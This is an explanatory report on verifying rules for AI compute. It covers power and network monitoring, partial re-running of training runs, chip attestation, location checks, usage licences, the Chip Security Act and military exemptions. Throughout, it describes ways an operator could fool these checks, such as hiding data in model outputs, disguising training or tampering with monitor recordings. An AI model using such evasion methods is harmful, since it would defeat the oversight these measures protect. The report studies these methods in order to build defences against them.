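A dishonest operator might try to smuggle information past the taps, for example in the timing of packets or in spare fields of their headers. The device would release packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite the spare fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate. The largest remaining leak is in the model's own answers. These vary slightly in ways that a re-run cannot reproduce, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the variation could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. For a site with 200,000 chips, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, that makes:

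0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the operator controls all the answers. Making inference exactly repeatable would prevent most of the leakage.

Taps at the boundary don't capture the work done inside. Tarn could secretly train a model, use it on site and send out only a short result, such as the solution to a research problem. In June 2026 the device was still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in only a few months.

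Taps between the chips would provide more direct evidence, because they would record numbers used in the computation. Baker and colleagues think that companies could add such taps to existing clusters, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. They list the analysis as an unsolved problem, since nobody has shown how to use all the data exchanged in a cluster to confirm that it ran only the claimed job. Taps on the cables between servers would also miss any job small enough to fit inside one server.

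### Recognising training from its power use

Power use and network traffic both follow a regular rhythm during training, more so than during inference, because the chips alternate between calculating, which draws more power, and exchanging results, which draws less.

The cheapest way to look for this rhythm is to use the sensors already in the chips. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected readings of power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities from nine types of Nvidia GPU during 1,404 runs. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest workloads, which included training disguised in ways the classifier had not been trained on, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The method also needs tamper-proof sensors, since an operator could otherwise replay readings from a permitted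 job.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) describe clamping an external probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it was not trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power while the chip updated the model's weights.

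Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise without showing it that disguise beforehand. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, but only 48–88%, depending on the model, under the fourth, which mixed small weight updates with inference. Adding a rule based on the power dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, a drawback even for a developer who escapes detection.

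Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so a determined operator will look for a disguise that those examples don't include. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a monitor that learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle, all on one H200. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

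It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was active for only half an hour of that time. At that rate, a verifier with a probe on every chip in Tarn's cluster would receive about 2,300 false alarms an hour. An alarm indicates only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts questions and may have an innocent explanation.

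The monitor's reliability depends on the recordings it learns from. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, so inspectors would soon notice the mistake. They might not notice if the operator had slipped some training into the recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold completely hid the best-disguised training run, without causing any extra alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with disguised training runs of their own. Undisguised training would not be a good enough test, because the compromised monitor still caught it.

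### One meter for a whole site

Putting a probe on every chip would mean installing and guarding a lot of equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) investigates whether one meter on a data centre's power supply could detect training instead. Each step of a large training run takes about a second, but slow chips and network faults make the rhythm drift, so the paper uses an algorithm that follows a drifting signal.

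In simulations, the algorithm detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the algorithm, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows. With a full day of data, the algorithm still detected at least 87% of these runs, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In small-scale tests, an operator using this disguise also needed 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model.

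These results are promising, but they come from a mathematical model of a data centre. The algorithm detects any job with a suitable rhythm, whether or not that job is training. In the simulated data centre with several jobs, the main job accounted for 90% of the AI hardware's peak power, so a training run that used only a small share of a busy site's power would be harder to find.

Reinforcement learning further complicates verification, because an honest job alternates between inference and training and so has both power signatures. If a rule limited training but allowed inference, the verifier would have to know how much of the job to count as training. Power readings could help time the phases, but would not identify the model or the data.

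### Re-running part of the job

A verifier can learn much more by repeating some of the work. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning, in which a developer saves its model's state at intervals so that someone else can re-run selected parts of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) developed this idea into a way for governments to check each other's training runs.

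In Shavit's scheme, chips would save snapshots of the weights in their memory at random moments and keep a hash of each. The operator would keep "training transcripts" containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, collect the hashes and ask the operator which transcript each snapshot came from. They would then test whether the training recorded in that transcript produced those weights. Shavit calculated that 771 chip inspections a year at a company with 100,000 H100s would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. This assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average.

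Shavit ruled out repeating the whole training run because it would take as much computation as the original, the operator would not want to reveal its data and weights, and the results would probably not match exactly. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running only parts, in a data centre that both sides trust. Because the operator would hand over the whole transcript, the check could cover almost any property of the run, including the model's design and data.

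If the verifier does not trust the operator's chips to take snapshots, the operator can save the model's state itself and give the verifier a hash each time. Once the operator has committed to all the hashes, the verifier randomly picks some segments of the job, each running from one saved state to the next. A small trusted cluster loads the state at the start of each segment, repeats the work and compares the result with the next saved state.

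### How many segments to check

The arithmetic is the same as for an inspector who samples registered chips. If a share f of the segments is false, the chance that n randomly chosen segments are all honest is (1 − f)ⁿ, so:

chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are false, re-running 300 segments chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. That chance is about the same for a job with 10,000 segments as for one with ten million.

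The formula assumes that the choice is random, that the operator cannot predict it, and that a false segment always fails. If false segments failed only half the time, the 95% would drop to 78%. Honest segments also have to pass. If 1% of them failed by accident, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms.

The most important assumption is that a cheater has to falsify 1% of the segments. If Tarn could get what it wanted by falsifying 0.1%, 300 checks would catch it only 26% of the time. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would raise that to 96%.

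Short segments take less compute to check but require more storage. Suppose Tarn declares 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its training run, and the trusted cluster has 500 H100s running at 40% utilisation. Each saved copy of the weights takes a terabyte, not counting the other data the software needs to resume training.

| Segments in the job | Storage for the weights | Compute for 300 checks | Time on the trusted cluster |
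|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 terabytes | 1.65 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 95 days |
| 100,000 | 100,000 terabytes | 1.65 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 days |

### Results that do not repeat exactly

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A re-run on 500 chips will usually add them in a different order from the original job on 20,000. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest operator can try to keep its changes small enough to pass. *OVIG* (2026) proposes comparing gradients, the quantities that determine how training adjusts the weights, and using experiments to set how large a difference to accept. Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

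Inference is easier to repeat exactly. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. The operator would have to record all of these and the random numbers used to choose each token. A reinforcement-learning job would need such records too, because its training data include the model's own attempts. If the model also used websites or other outside tools, the operator would have to save their replies.

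Researchers have now tested partial re-running on real training runs, though only small ones. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a program that records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats about 1% of the updates. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by 11%. It caught almost every attempt to add, remove or replace enough training data to matter.

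Liu and Sharma designed the program to make published research more trustworthy, and it suits that purpose better than it suits verifying a treaty. It runs on the developer's machines and assumes that the developer cannot tamper with its protected core, but a state with skilled hackers and full control of the hardware might be able to do so. A separate trusted cluster would remove the need for that assumption but would need the saved states and transcripts.

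The verifier can also focus on suspicious parts of a job. Proof-of-Learning prioritized segments where the weights changed most, and *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses telemetry to help choose what to re-run. This can save effort, but an operator that knew the selection rule could make its false segments look ordinary. Some segments should therefore still be chosen at random.

### Accounting for the rest of the cluster

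Even a perfect re-run checks only the work that Tarn declared. To look for undeclared work, the verifier can compare the declaration with the cluster's capacity. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, Tarn's chips could have done:

20,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Tarn declared 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves 0.7 × 10²⁵ unexplained. That gap is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but a second 90-day period with the same gap would bring the unexplained total to 1.4 × 10²⁵.

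Measurement errors of 10% could account for the whole gap. If the verifier has overestimated the capacity by that much, the error explains about 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of it. If Tarn's declared total is also 10% too low, the cluster's capacity would be about 5.6 × 10²⁵ and the honest work about 6.05 × 10²⁵, so there would be no gap. But if both errors run the other way, the capacity would be about 6.8 × 10²⁵ and the honest work just under 5 × 10²⁵, for a gap of about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold. The verifier can't tell from the account alone which case is true.

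The capacity figure also depends on utilisation. If Tarn's engineers secretly achieved 45% instead of 40%, the cluster could have done 7.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the gap would double to 1.5 × 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues list predicting the best achievable utilisation for a given job among the problems researchers still have to solve.

### Using energy to narrow the gap

An electricity meter can't establish on its own what ran on a cluster, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's clock speed and voltage, all of which the operator controls. Tarn could reduce the energy its declared work uses and run hidden work with the energy saved, without changing the total on the meter.

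Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an operator could hide in this way. They measured the Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, and expressed the hidden work as a multiple of what the chip could do at its peak 16-bit speed. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of that peak. Each declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51. The hidden work could then reach:

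0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The result can exceed one because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It is an upper bound that real schedules may never reach, because it assumes every condition favours the cheat at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's peak capacity while using the same energy as an honest job.

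The bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as the AI calculations tested | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was loaded and running throughout | 0.059 |

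Re-running the declared work looks very valuable here, but only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the original job. Kimpson and colleagues found no method that a verifier could use today to establish it. Without one, the bound stays at about 1. An antenna near the chips might eventually pick up the clock frequency.

Even 0.059 is a lot of work on a large cluster. At peak speed, Tarn's 20,000 H100s could do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If the A100 figure also held for H100s, Tarn could hide 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the gap in its account. So far, power readings are much better evidence of the kind of work a chip did than of the amount.

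### The Oxford Martin scheme

Harack and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose combining outside measurement with re-running computations. States would install narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres to produce tamper-resistant evidence of the computing done there. They would also build a "mutually verified data center", whose hardware and software both sides had inspected, to analyse sensitive information without revealing it to either side.

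Harack and colleagues deliberately make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to spread the training of large models over many sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of compute produces much more capable models.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail.

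These assumptions make the scheme more robust but also more expensive. The first, for instance, means that small data centres need the devices too.

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Later experiments have neither confirmed nor refuted this informed forecast about engineering and politics. They have shown that several parts of a verification system can work on single chips, in simulations or on small models, but nobody has yet shown the parts working together on a cluster like Tarn's against an operator that is trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that it will remain possible to circumvent the technical methods until research has made substantial progress.

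### Protecting secrets and instruments

While re-running a job, a trusted cluster would hold the operator's most valuable secrets, including weights, data and code. Both sides would have to be sure that only the agreed result left the building. They would also have to trust the cluster's chips, which is difficult if one side's companies made them. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

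A zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, could in principle replace the trusted cluster. *OVIG* describes current versions as computationally demanding and hard to use for large models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that proves one training update in a little under a second, but for a model with 10 million parameters, 50,000 times smaller than Tarn's.

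Measuring instruments can expose secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier research that used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's design and weights, and even the text users had typed. An operator could reasonably refuse to let a rival state attach a probe that takes millions of readings a second. A meter on the whole site's power supply that takes two readings a second would presumably expose much less, but it would also give the verifier weaker evidence.

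The verifier has to protect its instruments in a building that the operator controls. Tarn might power some chips from a supply that bypasses the meter, or run a cable around the network tap. A cluster could also send signals by radio or through its power lines. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume that someone physically monitors the site, and Baker and colleagues want tamper-proof enclosures for the servers, which engineers still have to develop. Inspectors could also bring a portable meter on unannounced visits and compare its readings with those of the permanent one. A mismatch would give them a reason to trace the cables, although they could not tell from it what the extra electricity was for.

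## Using security features built into AI chips

Recent AI chips contain security features that protect a cloud customer's work from other customers and from the cloud provider. An authority could use the same features to learn what software a chip is running, roughly where it is and, eventually, what work it has done. This evidence would come from the chip itself, whereas meters and network taps sit outside it, where an operator can try to bypass them. But the operator also has physical possession of the chip and may have years to attack it.

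### Secure boot and attestation

Every AI chip needs firmware, the low-level software that controls its hardware. Secure boot checks this firmware at start-up. The manufacturer signs each approved version with a private key, and the chip runs a version only if its signature matches a public key built into the chip, so altered firmware is rejected. But the check happens inside the chip, so an outsider learns nothing from it. An old version with a known flaw may also still have a valid signature.

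Attestation, a signed statement by the chip of what hardware and software it is running, gives the outsider something to examine:

1. The verifier sends the chip a random number, so that the operator cannot reuse an old report.
2. The chip puts the random number in a report, along with hashes of its firmware and security settings.
3. It signs the report. On Nvidia's H100, trust in the signature goes back to keys that Nvidia fused into the chip during manufacture, as Samar Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.
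4. The verifier uses Nvidia's certificates to confirm that the signature came from a genuine H100, then compares the hashes with those of approved firmware.

In a cloud data centre, the verifier is usually software in a protected part of the server's main processor, but a regulator could run the check on its own computer.

A valid report shows only that somebody used a genuine chip's key. The verifier still has to trust that Nvidia guarded its own keys and designed the chip honestly, and that the factory built what Nvidia designed. It also has to assume that the firmware has no serious flaws and that the operator has not extracted the key. A Californian regulator checking a Californian company might accept these assumptions. China would have less reason to rely on keys made by an American company, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip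 verification.

### Hiding a workload and proving a fact about it

Confidential computing adds a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer, wants to run its model on rented chips without letting the cloud provider read the model or the data. Tarn sends the encrypted model and asks for an attestation report. After using the report to confirm that the environment is genuine and contains only Tarn's code, Tarn sends the decryption key to the environment over an encrypted connection.

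Tarn could use the same hardware to prove a test result to a regulator. Suppose the law requires a test of whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Tarn and the regulator first agree on a test program, and each keeps a hash of it. Tarn then loads the program and its encrypted weights into the protected environment, and the regulator adds the encrypted test questions. The program releases only the model's score and a hash of its weights. The hardware signs a report covering this output and the program's hash. The regulator can then confirm that the agreed program produced the score, without seeing the weights or showing Tarn the questions.

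This test still does not show which model Tarn's customers are using. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the code and weights being evaluated are the same as those used in training or deployment. For Tarn, the software that answers customers would also have to run in a protected environment and produce the same hash of the weights.

Other facts are harder to prove. To show that it never trained on a forbidden dataset, Tarn would have to do the whole training run in protected environments. It would also need other evidence that it had not trained a second model on ordinary chips.

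A further obstacle is that, according to Ansari, Nvidia's confidential computing does not yet support workloads that use several GPUs. This would rule out any frontier training run. It would even rule out the weapons test, because the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model take up a terabyte, which requires at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. However, Ansari's source for this limit dates from 2024, and Nvidia had already suggested that its next generation would remove it.

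### Measuring distance by delay

A chip that can sign messages can also help to show where it is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, then:

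greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The operator can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so if the operator has its own radio links, the safe upper limit on the chip's distance would be about 1,500 km.

Either figure could be good enough for export controls. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply through fibre from a chip in Shenzhen. A reply within 10 milliseconds would therefore rule out Shenzhen, but a 30-millisecond reply would not show that the chip was in China, because a slow connection in Singapore could cause the same delay.

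Several landmark servers can narrow the area, since the chip must lie within range of all of them. But each extra millisecond of processing or network delay adds 100 km to the bound. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A single server could achieve that only if the total unexplained delay stayed below about a third of a millisecond.

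Even a very precise location would not reveal who was using the chip or what it was running. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Singapore, and the chip would correctly report that it was in Singapore. As Scher and Thiergart warn, someone who extracted the chip's private key could also fake its location, for instance by using a cheap computer in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A chip that stops responding may be broken, unplugged or stolen.

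Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari summarises, estimate that the method would need only several dozen landmark servers and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

### What Nvidia offers

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it combines server readings with measurements of signal delay and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is probably a few percent of the world's AI chips at most. Nvidia gave no start date for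 the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

Nvidia made the announcement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators asked him about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singaporean provider with about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

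Fleet Intelligence would help in a case like Megaspeed's, because Nvidia could see which chips had never reported or had stopped reporting. It would help less against a front company that bought servers from a dealer and never claimed to be a cloud provider.

The chip industry has opposed making such checks compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". His account comes from an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company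 did not respond when the magazine asked about his account. Nvidia's decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on customers is better evidence that at least a basic version of such tracking is feasible.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the text includes the Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines. It also reported that the text was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days.

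The Act has grown more flexible since its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported AI chips. A revision that July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), changed this to one year. The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the defence bill in June kept the one-year deadline and let Commerce choose among several "chip security mechanisms", including:

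- periodic audits at the place where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips
- periodic written confirmations, from American or other trusted companies, that they can account for all their chips
- signal-delay checks using landmark servers

Under this text, Commerce could require different mechanisms for different countries or companies, so it might never require delay checks. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a company could move anything incriminating off the site before the inspectors arrived. This is a good objection to audits on their own, but if Commerce combined them with delay checks, a company would also have to explain where its chips had been between visits.

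Huizenga's version would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and make companies report chips that fail a check or show signs of tampering. It would apply to chips only when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not cover chips inside the United States, or chips already abroad until they changed hands or crossed another border. Commerce could waive the rules if they harmed American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

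The Act would help an authority find chips but not check what they computed, which would require the chips to do more than reply to a signal.

### What is ready and what is not

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms proposed in policy papers and rated how close each was to use. Some appear at more than one readiness level, because a simple version may work before a secure one does. This table separates chip features from other methods.

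| Readiness in April 2026 | Features of the chip | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | None | Cloud records, power monitoring, trade data, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, attestation on existing commercial chips | Customer identification, chip registries |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant FLOP counters, proofs about workloads, attestation that can resist a state, usage licences, off-switches | Records of training that inspectors can check |
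| Speculative | Built-in limits on networking, approval of training runs by several parties | |

Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Given Nvidia's tool, the rating for location checks seems to have been too cautious for customers who cooperate. The rating still looks right for customers determined to cheat, because nobody has shown that such a tool can withstand a skilled operator with physical access to the chips.

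The chip features a treaty would need most are also the least developed. A domestic regulator can do much of its work with inspections and cloud records, because courts can enforce its orders. Rival states would want evidence that neither side could fake, such as a reliable count of each chip's operations.

### Usage licences

An H100 already counts its floating-point operations and the data it exchanges with other chips. But its designers meant these counters for finding faults, and software can access them through the firmware, so a dishonest operator might alter the readings.

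A usage licence would combine a better-protected counter with a limit. The chip would hold an allowance of operations and count down as it worked. When the allowance ran out, the chip would need a new licence signed by an authority. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. If the authority granted each of Tarn's chips that much at a time, a stolen chip in constant use would stop within about a week, even if the thief never connected it to the internet. The authority would also know the maximum amount of computing Tarn could have done, but not what Tarn had used it for.

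In one detailed design, by Petrie, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each check the licence and control a piece of essential circuitry. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would therefore take up at most:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of an H100's transistors

Ansari thinks this budget looks tight once designers add protection against attackers who manipulate a chip's voltage or measure its power use to extract secrets. The research organisation RAND describes a less drastic design, which would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expired. The commercial part of the idea is not new, since Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

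### Sealed enclosures

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put the controls in a separate processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor. It could count operations, keep hashes of the training data, save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip could exchange data with. If somebody broke into the enclosure, the processor would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

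One secure enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who defeated it would control everything. Designers also don't yet know how much the second processor would slow down the AI chip. FlexHEG's developers are confident that some version is feasible, but they accept that early versions may have to compromise on security and that high physical security could take several years to achieve.

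Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Using existing chips would avoid the longest delay in most hardware proposals, the wait for new chips to replace old ones.

### Replacing the chips

Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If development began at the end of 2026, the chips would therefore become sufficiently widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

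Old chips that lack these features would still matter. If a government hid 1% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 and kept them running, those 160,000 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 18 days at 40% utilisation. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. Until they do, inspectors would need to track the old ones or measure them from outside.

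A long delay also threatens the plan's main source of leverage, the small number of companies that design and make most AI chips. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari worries that production may spread to more countries before the controls are ready.

### Security holes and surveillance

Each feature that lets an authority examine or stop a chip gives attackers another target. Researchers repeatedly broke into Intel's SGX, an earlier trusted execution environment, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. The H100's protections were also not designed to withstand someone who can open the chip. A flaw in an off-switch could let a hostile state disable a rival's data centres.

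Ansari replies that the protection needed depends on the opponent. A company trying to avoid a fee will mostly attack the software, and existing methods can usually stop these attacks. A state laboratory could cut into a chip and rewire it, but would struggle to do this to thousands. It might do better to insert a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, which would then be in every copy. Because no chip can resist every attack, Ansari recommends aiming for chips that reveal tampering to an inspector. This would work in a treaty with inspections but would do little for export controls, because smugglers would not let inspectors examine their chips.

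Surveillance is easier to limit, because a location check could report only that a chip was in a permitted country, and a protected environment could release only a test result. But a system that also collects readings from the servers, as Fleet Intelligence does, raises the same privacy problem as cloud providers' own measurements.

### Lost sales and remote shutdown

Chip companies fear that foreign customers will buy elsewhere if American chips report on them. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which supports the Chip Security Act, quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who said the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected the gap to reach seventeen times by 2027. If he is right, few customers will switch just to avoid a location check, but they might well accept much less powerful chips to avoid ones that could be turned off from abroad.

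Perhaps for this reason, Huizenga's version of the Act includes a clause providing that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require off-switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or any physical change to a chip. The clause does not forbid them, so it might not reassure a worried customer much.

### Who holds the keys

An authority that could refuse licences would have great power over every company and country that depended on the chips. It could punish political opponents, favour established companies or threaten an ally in a trade dispute. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification tool that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. FlexHEG's developers similarly propose requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve each licence.

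The effect of such a rule depends on how many signatures it requires and whether chips run or stop by default. Suppose that five governments each hold a key. If a chip needed all five signatures to renew its licence, any one government could stop it by not signing. If it needed three, no single government could stop the chip or keep it running, but a deadlock could shut down hospitals and banks along with the forbidden cluster. The governments could instead let chips run by default and require three signatures to switch one off. That would be safer for ordinary users, but a violator could disconnect its chips so that the order never reached them.

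Nobody has built a prototype of this kind of shared control. Ansari's open questions include who would choose the governments and what should happen when one does not respond.

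## Applying rules inside classified and military facilities

To check what a computing cluster did, an authority usually needs someone to let inspectors in, answer questions or attach equipment. At a classified facility, doing any of this without permission may be a crime. The law may also exempt the facility from the AI rule being enforced.

### What classification changes

To see classified material in the United States, a person needs a security clearance and a "need to know", meaning their job requires that particular information. The building and its network also need official approval. The federal government controls all of this, so a state or foreign inspector could enter only with its consent. Clearance can be slow even for a willing company. Anthropic waited 18 months for the clearance that let it support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern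 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Officials can also conceal that a programme exists. For the most sensitive "special access programs", the defence secretary can limit reports to the chair and senior minority member of each congressional defence committee, so nobody else in Congress would know to ask for the records.

Compute accounting is incomplete when it excludes secret sites. For example, a cloud provider might declare every chip except those in its classified halls. If those halls held 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. An authority that didn't know the number of chips could not rule out an undeclared training run above California's threshold.

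### European exemptions

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also exempts AI systems that any type of organisation supplies or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so the exemption covers a private contractor running a targeting system for an army as well as the army itself.

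*Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies exempting military and defence uses from the EU AI Act on the grounds that they fall under public international law and the EU treaties' special provisions on defence. The Act still applies when someone uses a military system for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily. It also covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes, though an army may use them for defence without complying. Article 2(3) exempts only systems used *exclusively* for military or defence purposes, so a developer could not exempt its public model by selling a copy to an army.

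The exemption is hard to apply in borderline cases. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, points out that national security is difficult to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. A system that searches for terrorists in railway stations could fall under either. The site also finds a conflict with EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when a government made telecoms companies hand over data for national security, so the court might read Article 2(3) more narrowly than its drafters intended. For now, an authority that doubted a claim of exclusive military use would need details of that use, which the operator could refuse to provide on grounds of secrecy.

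The convention on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature has similar gaps. According to the European Commission's (2025) summary, it excludes national security activities on the understanding that states conduct them in line with human rights law and with respect for democratic institutions. It excludes national defence altogether, without that understanding.

### The American memorandum of June 2026

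In the United States, the exemption depends on the computer system where a model runs. Civilian agencies follow AI guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. Separate rules cover "national security systems," which are used for purposes such as intelligence, commanding forces or operating weapons. The same model could therefore be subject to different rules at a veterans' hospital and at the National Security Agency.

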